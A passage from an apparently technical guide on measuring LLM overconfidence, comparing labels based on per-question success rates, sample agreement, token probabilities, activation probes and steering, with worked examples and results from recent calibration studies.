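When N is 1, this is the ordinary expected Brier score. For q = 0.9 and p = 0.7, sampling 20 answers instead of one cuts the luck term, p(1 − p)/N, from 0.21 to 0.0105 and leaves the miscalibration term at 0.04. The developer can also remove the luck term on average by subtracting s(1 − s)/(N − 1), where s is the observed share of right answers. With 14 right answers out of 20, that gives 0.04 − 0.011 = 0.029.

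### What the label applies to

The +0.20 gap on the Seattle question describes a combination of question, prompt, model and sampling setting, not any one of the 20 responses. The success rate of 0.70 comes from 14 right answers and six wrong ones, so a developer who copies the "overconfident" label onto each response will apply it to 14 correct answers.

Questions with mixed results are easy to find. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) samples eight answers per question and keeps only the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. After further filtering, between 362 and 2,775 questions remain for each combination of model and subject.

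A change to any part of the combination can change the rate. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a two-day-old boy is vomiting and has a swollen abdomen. Given only his history, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right disease in two of ten answers, though its confidence before training was 0.96. When the prompt also included an X-ray and a biopsy, all ten answers were right and the confidence was 1.00. The rate also depends on the model. On the same set of diagnosis problems, it averaged 0.44 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.71 for Kimi K2.6.

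The question success rate is a fair standard for confidence stated before an answer, but a poor one for confidence stated afterwards. Suppose the model states 95% each time it answers "San Jose" and 40% each time it answers "Seattle". These figures are informative, since their average Brier score over the 20 answers is 0.05, compared with 0.21 for stating 70% every time. Yet against the shared rate of 0.70, the 14 correct "San Jose" answers count as overconfident by 0.25 and the six wrong "Seattle" answers as underconfident by 0.30.

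*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into training. Its models state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The reward compares the first with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the question, and the second with whether the particular answer was correct. For comparison, other models were trained with these two targets swapped. On three question sets unlike the training data, the models with matched targets had a lower ECE at both model sizes. For the larger model on trivia questions, ECE was 0.111 with matched targets and 0.256 with swapped ones. On mathematics problems like those in training, matching helped the larger model, but the smaller one did slightly better with the targets swapped (0.024 against 0.028). All these figures are for the confidence stated after the answer, so they show how training that confidence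 on a question-level rate affects its calibration. They are weaker evidence about the confidence stated before reasoning.

Activations inside a model also suggest that its ability to answer a question is separate from its ability to judge its answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) found activations in Google's Gemma 3 27B, just after an answer, that predicted whether the model would change the answer on a second attempt and whether the new answer would be right. To test whether these activations only reflected how likely the model was to answer correctly, the paper estimated its success rate on each of 7,227 trivia questions by drawing 20 answers at temperature 1 and taking the share that were right. The activations remained predictive when the analysis included this success rate, and a separate check ruled out the wording and length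 of the text as the explanation.

In that study, Gemma reconsidered answers generated at temperature 0, while the success rates came from samples at temperature 1. That is reasonable when the rate is used to measure knowledge. It would be a mistake to use the same rates to label the temperature-0 answers as overconfident, because the rates describe a different sampling setting.

### How temperature changes the rate

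At temperature T, a model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Low temperatures favor the likeliest token, and at temperature 0 the model always chooses it. Suppose a single token decides between "San Jose" and "Seattle", and the model's stated confidence is always 65%:

| Temperature | Success rate if San Jose has probability 0.6 | Gap | Success rate if San Jose has probability 0.4 | Gap |
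|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.35 | 0 | +0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.31 | +0.34 |
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.40 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.55 | +0.10 | 0.45 | +0.20 |

In the first case, the same model is underconfident at temperature 0 and overconfident at temperature 2, even though its knowledge and stated confidence stay the same.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured such curves for four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, which reduced the standard error to about 0.01. For nearly every question, the success rate either started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a peak and then fell. The eventual fall, which the two-token example lacks, happens because a very high temperature makes the output close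 to random. For some fairly easy questions, the peak came at a temperature just above 0, so a little randomness was enough to stop the model from giving the same wrong answer every time.

A commercial model's answers can vary even at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks. A success rate measured at temperature 0 may therefore fall between 0 and 1 for reasons unrelated to the question.

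It makes sense to measure the label at the sampling settings users will get, because a success rate measured at temperature 1 is weak evidence of how often a product running at 0.2 will succeed.

### Whether this is the uncertainty a user cares about

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides a model's uncertainty into three sources: an ambiguous question, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness in choosing tokens. Repeated sampling from one model with one prompt varies only the third. The other two may or may not show up as differences between the answers. An ambiguous question may spread the answers over several readings, but a model with a gap in its knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time.

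Before an answer arrives, a user should want to know the success rate, because it is the chance that the system will get this question right. It can also help a developer decide whether to send the question to a stronger model. Once the user has an answer, how often the model would have answered differently matters only as evidence about whether this answer is right.

Repeated sampling has a deeper problem when the answers don't vary. In the earlier example, a model states 70% on 1,000 questions, always gets 700 of them right and always gets the other 300 wrong. Repeated sampling can reveal this pattern, but it gives the same labels as the outcome standard: underconfident by 0.30 on the 700 questions and overconfident by 0.70 on the 300. If nothing available to the model distinguished the 300 from the rest, 70% was a reasonable confidence for each question. Question-conditioned calibration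 would require the model to know in advance which questions it will fail, so missing that standard isn't necessarily a sign of exaggeration.

Repeated sampling therefore improves on a single outcome only when the answers vary. If a model runs at a low temperature or has firmly learned a wrong fact, samples after the first add almost no information.

### Agreement and accuracy

Marking the draws requires the correct answers, which a developer doesn't have for most real questions. Counting how often the draws agree requires no answer key, so many researchers use agreement as a measure of confidence, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does for financial questions. Agreement and accuracy can be far apart. These are four possible results from 20 draws, where agreement is the share giving the commonest answer:

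| Answers | Agreement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 give the same right answer, 2 are wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 12 give one right answer, 6 give another, 2 are wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| All 20 give the same wrong answer | 1.00 | 0 |
| All 20 give different wrong answers | 0.05 | 0 |

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the third row. They took a model's wrong answers at temperature 0, drew 15 more answers to each question at temperature 0.5, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. These are 2024 models, so the counts may not hold for current ones.

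Semantic entropy, a common detector based on agreement, measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. In Tan and colleagues' tests on four models and two question sets, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for telling right answers from inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for telling them from self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. A second model can help, because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

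### Calibrated agreement

Agreement among samples can still be well calibrated over a set of questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this for agreement in meaning rather than exact wording. They sampled answers at temperature 1 and had another language model shorten each to a standard form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of samples with the most common meaning as the confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

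Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated in this sense when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that training removes easily corrected errors. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by shifting some of that probability elsewhere. It can make that shift only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is hard when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Base models that reasoned step by step were not reliably calibrated, and neither were models further trained to follow instructions, which include nearly all the models people use. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) also treats an answer's frequency as a measure of the model's uncertainty that may need to be corrected using separate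 questions with known answers.

Even perfect semantic calibration doesn't make agreement equal to the success rate on each question. Suppose a model is semantically calibrated on ten questions where its most common answer has a 70% share. That answer is right on seven of them, so the success rate on each of those is at least 0.70. It is wrong on the other three, where the success rate is at most 0.30. Agreement is 70% on all ten, so it would be a poor target for a label meant to distinguish questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

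### Questions with several right answers

Agreement can also be too low when the model knows more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions about headache drugs. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model gives acetaminophen in 18 of 20 answers, so acetaminophen gets a confidence of 0.9. Asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it gives acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen 12 times. It is again right 18 times out of 20, but acetaminophen now gets a confidence of only 0.3.

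They then wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers each. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Average agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |

Agreement among the model's answers overstated its accuracy by 3 percentage points on questions with one right answer and understated it by 26 points on questions with six. The model's stated confidence was far too high on both. The drop in agreement was almost three times as large for this model as for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model knew more of the right answers and alternated between them.

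Wang and colleagues address this by adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of relying on the most common one. On the full mixture of questions, this raised the AUROC slightly, from 75.3% for agreement to 76.7%. Adding probabilities doesn't help detect a wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability.

The success rate doesn't have this problem as long as the answer key is complete. If the key for the second headache question listed only acetaminophen, the 12 ibuprofen answers would count as errors and the measured rate would fall from 0.90 to 0.30. The incomplete key would then make a stated confidence of 90% look overconfident by 60 percentage points.

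## Compare stated confidence with the model's internal signals

Measuring a model's success rate on one question requires an answer key, which developers rarely have once a product is in use. They can instead use the internal-confidence standard, which counts a response as overconfident if it expresses more certainty than the model's internal state supports.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean a match between a model's stated and internal confidence. Faithfulness applies to each answer separately, unlike calibration. A model that always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated if 60% of its answers are correct, but it is unfaithful whenever its internal confidence is higher or lower than 60%.

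Yona and colleagues also argue that faithfulness is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. In the studies they review, the AUROC of a model's confidence on factual questions usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85, so confidence often fails to separate errors from correct answers. A model could still report how uncertain it is. They call a wrong answer an "honest mistake" if the model's internal confidence was high and the answer expressed that confidence. The confident-and-wrong label would mark such an answer as overconfident even though it meets the faithfulness standard.

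### How to make the label

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an internal measure of confidence and a margin.
2. Let the model answer, and record the measure for that answer.
3. Ask the model how likely the answer is to be right.
4. Subtract the internal figure from the stated one. If the difference is larger than the margin, label the response overconfident.

The stated confidence for the Seattle answer is 0.30 above the token probability, so the answer would get the label at any margin below 0.30. The margin should be larger than the typical change in stated confidence when you ask for it twice. Otherwise, noise in the stated confidence will produce many of the labels.

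Most of the difficulty is in the first step, measuring the model's internal confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) used agreement among sampled answers and compared it with how decisively a response was worded. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) used the ordinary average of the token probabilities, and Kim and Kang used the geometric mean. The choice of measure can change whether a response is labelled overconfident. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.37. A stated confidence of 0.60 is then 0.08 too low by the ordinary average and 0.23 too high by the geometric mean.

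Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found disagreements of this kind in practice. They studied models that reason at length before answering. A second model rated how decisive each step of the reasoning sounded, D, from 0 to 1, and they compared this with an internal confidence for the same step, C. Their score for a step is

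1 − |D − C|.

The score falls whether a step sounds too sure or not sure enough, so a label for overconfidence also needs the sign of D − C. They measured C in three ways: from activations combined with token probabilities, from token probabilities alone, and from how often ten resampled continuations were consistent with the original step. These are average differences, D − C, for two of their models:

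| | Activations | Token probabilities | Resampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, competition mathematics | +0.071 | −0.075 | +0.100 | 63% |
| QwQ-32B, expert questions in many fields | −0.275 | −0.062 | −0.155 | 11% |

The DeepSeek model sounded overconfident by two measures and underconfident by the third. The third measure's scale is partly arbitrary. Its raw score has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divided it by 8 and capped the result at 1. Dividing by 10 instead could have changed the gap from −0.075 to as much as +0.107.

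QwQ-32B's stated confidence was lower than its internal confidence on all three measures, so a developer using this standard would call its reasoning underconfident on average. But 89% of its answers were wrong, and a user who relied on them would usually have been misled.

### Agreement on single answers

If stated confidence closely followed an internal measure, there would be few mismatches to label. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models on ten tasks. In eight tasks, the model chose from a fixed set of options and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The internal measure was the probability it gave to the option it chose. In the other two, the model wrote its own answers, and the internal measure was how much five sampled answers varied in meaning.

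On the eight multiple-choice tasks, the correlation between stated and internal confidence on single items averaged 0.135. At that level, one measure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.483. A developer who saw only the correlation between averages could wrongly conclude that the two measures agree about individual responses.

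The correlation can be low even when every gap is small. Models trained to follow instructions often put nearly all their probability on one option and state high confidence. If every token probability is between 0.95 and 1 and every stated confidence is 90% or 100%, the two can be uncorrelated although no gap exceeds 0.10. In the regression analysis by Zhang and colleagues, more varied stated confidence was associated with a higher correlation but also larger gaps.

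Adding irrelevant material to the prompt (criticism, praise or unrelated text) also raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the internal measure. Zhang and colleagues still recommend looking for answers with high stated but low internal confidence, and suggest sampling more answers or abstaining in those cases. They note that token probabilities are only a proxy for the model's uncertainty, so a large gap is a reason to check an answer but doesn't prove that the model exaggerated.

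### Where the stated figure comes from

A gap between a model's stated confidence and its internal signals could arise because the model misreports its internal confidence, or because the researcher measured the wrong signal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates what models report by tracing the computation in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model a trivia question and the answer it had produced earlier, then asked for its confidence. The model could compute its confidence when it reaches the request, or compute it right after reading the answer and retrieve it later.

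The evidence favors the second explanation. The newline just after the answer comes before the request for confidence, so its activations can't depend on that request. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced these activations in a high-confidence case with those from a low-confidence case, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between cases with similar confidence had much less effect, so the activations encoded confidence and not only the content of the answer. Making the same swap one token later didn't shift stated confidence in this way.

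They also blocked information from passing between parts of the text. With a short prompt, preventing the final position from getting information from the newline changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases. Preventing it from getting information directly from the question and answer changed the stated confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. Experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small also suggested that the stated confidence depends on the newline.

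The stored signal differs from the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the newline explained 38%. The model seems to evaluate its answer after producing it, using information that the token probabilities don't contain. Stated confidence can therefore differ from token probability even if the model reports its own evaluation exactly.

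That evaluation may still be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one linear probe to predict the share of 50 sampled answers to a question that were right, and another to predict the confidence the model would state. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

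Directions at right angles can still carry related information, so Miao and Ungar also removed ten accuracy-predicting directions from the activations and retrained the confidence probe. It kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. When they removed ten confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%. The two signals are therefore largely but not completely separate.

The result also depends on whether the request asks the model to solve the problem as well as rate its confidence. When the model only rated its confidence, the activations that separated high from low confidence partly aligned with those that separated high from low accuracy, with a similarity of up to +0.26. When it did both in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Many tests ask for both at once, so some of the overconfidence they measure may come from this format.

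Miao and Ungar then changed the stated confidence by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. On mathematics problems, steering moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. In their two-stage correction, the accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly, and steering then brings the stated confidence close to that estimate. The correction reduced ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

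The external probe supplies the number and steering only makes the model state it, so the improvement shows that a developer can control the stated confidence, not that the model has learned to use its own accuracy signal.

These two studies show that "more than its internal state supports" is ambiguous. If the internal state is the stored evaluation that produces the stated figure, the two should nearly agree, and few responses will be labelled overconfident. The phrase could also refer to whatever in the activations best predicts accuracy. Large gaps are common on that reading, but the model may not be using the information. This second reading comes close to comparing stated confidence with rational credence, counting the activations as evidence.

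### Probes as the internal measure

The best evidence that a model's activations can give better confidence estimates than the model states comes from forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict real events from news articles. The model made ten forecasts on each of 302 questions and stated a probability that each forecast was right. The researchers also trained a probe on separate questions to predict from the activations whether a forecast would prove correct.

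The probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts the model stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44% of the time. If the probe gave 70% to a forecast stated at 93%, the developer would label that forecast overconfident by 23 percentage points without waiting for the event.

However, the probe was no better at ranking forecasts (the two AUROCs were 0.756 and 0.758). A developer could probably have achieved much of the improvement in ECE without using the model's internal signals, by replacing each stated level with the share of earlier forecasts at that level that were right. Sarfati and colleagues made this kind of correction in a separate test on competition mathematics, with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE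 than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143, although the probe ranked answers better.

Sarfati and colleagues' results for two general-purpose models are stronger evidence that internal signals contain information missing from stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.255 and an AUROC of 0.691, while the probe had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.783. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE was 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.054 for the probe, but the improvement in AUROC was uncertain once they excluded cases where the reasoning already contained a draft of the answer. They conclude that overconfidence is mainly a failure of self-report rather than self-knowledge. The GLM-4.5-Air results support this conclusion better than the main forecasting result does.

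It is also unclear how much the forecasting probe's score depends on the particular response. Probes that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, also reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Such a probe gives all ten forecasts on a question the same score, so most of the signal may reflect the question's difficulty. If so, the forecasting probe has the same limitation as a question success rate.

A probe can also detect an error without estimating the chance of success. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes inserted a wrong result into an earlier step. For example, they added 1 to a result, multiplied it by ten or used the wrong unit. Linear probes distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in each of five model setups, and above 0.91 on types of error left out of their training.

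Yet the same probes could barely predict which inserted errors would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. These figures are imprecise because most of the models solved only 23–31% of the problems even without an inserted error, leaving few correct answers for an error to change. Still, they are far below 0.98. If a developer used one of these probes as the internal measure, a high error score alongside a stated confidence of 100% would reveal a conflict, but not the confidence the model should have stated.

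When Goel and colleagues asked these models for confidence scores, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores. They conclude that stated confidence works as a yes-or-no check of whether an answer looks plausible, not as a graded estimate. That fits their models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, on this task, but it doesn't hold for models in general. Zhang and colleagues found that larger base models gave more varied scores, and Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as a probe did.

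### The population behind the probe

The main objection to using a probe as the internal measure is that its output is based on other answers. Developers usually train such a probe with the logarithmic score, under which the best output is the share of right answers among training examples with similar activations. An output of 0.60 therefore means that roughly 60% of similar training answers were right. Subtracting it from the stated confidence applies the success-probability standard, with the activations as the specified information. This still relies on a reference class, but the training set and the fitting procedure determine it, so the developer no longer picks it by hand.

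The choice of training set can change whether a response is labelled overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a developer trains a probe on questions the model answers correctly 50% of the time, and the probe gives an answer a 0.60 probability of being right. The activations have then raised the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1. A second probe is trained on easier questions, which the model answers correctly 80% of the time, so the odds start at 4:1. If the activations raise them by the same factor, they become 6:1, and the second probe gives a probability of 0.86. A stated confidence of 0.75 is therefore 0.15 too high according to the first probe and 0.11 too low according to the second, although the response and its activations are the same.

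The ECE of Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe rose from 0.044 on questions like those in its training to 0.140 on a new set written from Al Jazeera's news coverage. It was still better calibrated there than stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.178, but a developer who used the probe to label single responses would have relied on much less accurate figures.

The label is still meaningful despite this objection. Activations contain far more detail about a response than a category such as "a question comparing two cities", and a developer can train the probe on the kind of questions users ask. But the label should include the probe and its training set, because a figure such as "overconfident by 0.15" depends on both.

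A probe's success also doesn't prove that the model could have stated the probe's more accurate figure. Kumaran and colleagues could predict whether an answer was right from the activations at certain positions in the text, but changing those activations had no effect on stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues offer some evidence of a closer connection. When they removed single news articles from the prompt or inserted misleading ones, the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. This shows that the two respond to similar evidence, but not that the model uses the information the probe detects.

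### Measures that need no fitting

One reply to the objection is to use a measure that nobody has fitted to outcomes, such as token probabilities or agreement among samples. Either can show a mismatch with the same model's stated confidence, whatever other questions the model has answered.

Token probabilities miss most of the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found after the answer. They can also be very inaccurate estimates of whether an answer is correct. In Miao and Ungar's mathematics test, the probability of the model's answer had an ECE of 68 to 75 percentage points, compared with 15 to 36 points for uncorrected stated confidence. When the two disagreed, the token probability was often a poor standard for judging stated confidence.

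Agreement between repeated answers has a clearer meaning. Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. But that doesn't tell a user how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 18 of 20 samples but states 70% confidence to account for its frequent errors on questions of this kind. Measured against agreement, it is underconfident by 0.20, although 70% may be exactly its chance of being right. A developer could convert the agreement figure into a chance of being right, but this requires outcomes from other questions, so the result would again depend on which questions were included.

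### Judging the same answer under two names

A developer can also compare two of the model's own statements. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked models to judge the same answer twice, once when it appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation and once when the user supplied it. If a model gives an answer 85% confidence as its own and 60% as the user's, the difference is +0.25. The test needs no outcomes, trained probe or access to activations, so it also works on commercial models.

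They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and measured confidence in three ways. These are the average increases, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is right | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

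Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in the model's turn, so for each question the model would have picked at most one of the four answers attributed to it. The experiment therefore shows how much attributing an answer to the model changes its confidence, which is not quite the same as how much a model overstates its confidence in answers it gives freely. They found the same pattern on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options. On MMLU questions with the options removed, the increases for the open models ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points.

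A model can reasonably give a higher figure for its own answer. If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right, a judge who knows nothing else about a question should raise an option's probability from 25% to 70% on learning that the model chose it. This evidence adds less for the model itself, which can also assess the answer directly, but there is no reason to expect a gap of exactly zero.

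A model could also pass this test with two confidence figures that are both much too high, as long as they are exaggerated equally. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but even when the user supplied the answers, the average totals ranged from 135% to 243%, depending on how the researchers asked.

The two figures also don't show which of them is closer to the truth. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend asking a model for its confidence with its answer presented as the user's, because this lowered ECE by 10 to 26 percentage points on average across the open models. They needed the correct answers to a whole set of questions to measure that reduction.

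## Train a probe on confident wrong answers

A more direct option for a developer who can grade a large set of answers is to train a probe on the confident-and-wrong label. The label doesn't reliably show whether any one response is overconfident, but a probe trained on it can still estimate the chance that a confident answer with given activations is wrong. Comparing that estimate with the stated confidence gives a measure of overconfidence.

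### Changing "yes" to "no"

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, trained a probe of this kind and used it to change the confidence a model states. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, 5,000 mathematics problems for training and another 5,000 for validation. At temperature 0, each model wrote its reasoning, a final answer, and a "yes" or "no" indicating whether it was confident. Among the answers marked "yes", the wrong ones were the probe's positive examples and the right ones were its negative examples.

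Qwen wrote "yes" on 97.5% of the validation problems, so these two groups contain nearly all its responses. Their approximate sizes can be worked out from Qwen's ECE of 21.9%. If the model puts almost all its probability on one of the two words, ECE is close to the share of responses that are wrong with a "yes" plus the share that are right with a "no". The second share is at most 2.5%, so about a fifth of the 5,000 responses were wrong with a "yes". The counts below assume 1,050 wrong answers with a "yes" and 3,825 right answers with a "yes".

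The method, probe-conditioned head intervention, acts on the six tokens of fixed text between the answer and the "yes" or "no". The model has already written its answer by then, so only the confidence can change.

1. The probe reads the activations at one of these tokens, in a middle layer, and gives a score p between 0 and 1.
2. If p is below 0.5, nothing happens.
3. If p is 0.5 or more, the method rescales the attention heads in the next four layers. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The method multiplies each head's output by 1 + (g − 1)p, where g is a number it has learned for that head.
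4. The model computes "yes" or "no" from the altered activations.

A head with g = 1 never changes. If g is 0.2 and p is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, so the head contributes about a third of what it otherwise would. Training adjusts Qwen's 128 values of g to push the model toward "no" on the wrong answers, with a penalty if its preference for "yes" on a right answer falls below 70% of the original level. The model and the probe stay fixed.

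Li and colleagues applied the method either at the last of the six tokens, from which the model computes its "yes" or "no", or at the first five together:

| | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Right answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unchanged | 21.9% | 0.665 | | |
| Qwen, last token | 11.7% | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, first five tokens | 9.2% | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
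| Gemma, unchanged | 26.3% | 0.768 | | |
| Gemma, last token | 16.9% | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma, first five tokens | 23.6% | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The last two columns give percentages of groups with very different sizes. At Qwen's last token, about 860 wrong answers and 410 right ones lost their "yes", so roughly a third of the answers marked down were right. With the first five tokens, about 665 wrong answers and 195 right ones did. A "yes" still became much more informative, as the share of Qwen's "yes" answers that were right rose from about 78% to about 95% with the last token and 90% with the first five.

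The improvement in AUROC is more impressive than the improvement in ECE. A developer could remove most of Qwen's ECE without any probe by replacing every "yes" with "78%", but that wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all the answers would then have the same score, so the AUROC, which Li and colleagues calculate from the probability of "yes", would fall toward 0.5.

It is less clear that the attention heads need to be involved. Li and colleagues compared their method with steering the activations along the average difference between wrong answers with a "yes" and wrong answers with a "no". Steering changed almost nothing, but Qwen wrote "no" so rarely that this difference was probably computed from few examples. They didn't test the simpler alternative of writing "no" whenever the probe's score reaches 0.5, which uses the same information without changing the model.

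The share of errors corrected also doesn't measure how well the probe detects them. Acting on Qwen's second token alone corrected only 0.2% of the wrong answers. When Li and colleagues also stopped the later layers from attending to anything before the fixed text except the problem itself, the same intervention corrected 80.6%. The restriction left the probe's input unchanged and corrected only 1.0% by itself. So the probe's signal was already usable at that token, but the change it triggered faded before it reached the "yes" or "no".

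Whether Qwen was overconfident depends on what "yes" means. The model had to write "yes" if confident and "no" if uncertain, but the prompt didn't define either as a probability. A group of "yes" answers that is 78% right is not overconfident if "yes" means "more likely right than wrong", but it is badly overconfident if "yes" means "at least 95% likely to be right". Li and colleagues' ECE treats the probability of the word "yes" as a stated chance of being right, so it counts most of Qwen's "yes" answers as claims of nearly 100% confidence. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by putting a threshold in the prompt or asking for a probability.

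### What the probe estimates

Suppose a developer trains a probe on confident answers only, using the logarithmic score. Because that score is strictly proper, the probe's best output for a given pattern of activations is the share of wrong answers among those with that pattern:

e = P(the answer is wrong | the model is confident, and its activations).

In practice, no pattern of activations repeats exactly, and a linear probe pools answers whose weighted sums of activations are similar. Li and colleagues instead fitted their probe by comparing the average activations of the two groups, but then calibrated its scores so they could be read as the same kind of estimate.

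The error rate is meaningful even though a label can't show whether a single response was overconfident. It counts unlucky errors along with the others, so the probe can estimate it without anyone having to separate the two.

The probe detects errors among confident answers, so even the calibrated model that states 90% on 1,000 answers and gets 900 right provides 100 positive examples. If the activations contain no information about which answers are wrong, the probe's best output is 0.10 for every answer and its AUROC is 0.5.

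Now suppose the activations divide the answers into two halves, with 10 errors in one half and 90 in the other. The best outputs are 0.02 and 0.18. There are 90,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in 44,100 of them and ties in 41,800, so the AUROC is

(44,100 + 20,900) / 90,000 = 0.72.

A monitor with this score would be useful, even though the model has no overall gap between confidence and accuracy. No other probe could do better with the same information, because most answers in the riskier half are right. Even a properly trained probe can therefore have an AUROC well below 1, because the activations may not contain enough information to do better.

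### Choosing and checking the labels

The choice of negative examples changes what the probe learns. A developer might label every confident error 1 and everything else 0, including answers the model was unsure about. The ideal output is then

P(confident | activations) × P(wrong | confident, activations).

A probe can do well on these labels by detecting only confidence. Suppose a model is confident on 500 of 1,000 answers and gets 100 of those wrong. A probe that scores every confident answer 1 and every other answer 0 has an AUROC of (500 + 200) / 900 = 0.78, although it doesn't distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using only "yes" answers in both classes.

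Grading errors are especially harmful to this label when the model is usually right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 confident answers are wrong, and the grader misjudges 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. On average, it marks 47.5 wrong answers and 47.5 right answers as wrong, so half the probe's positive examples are right answers.

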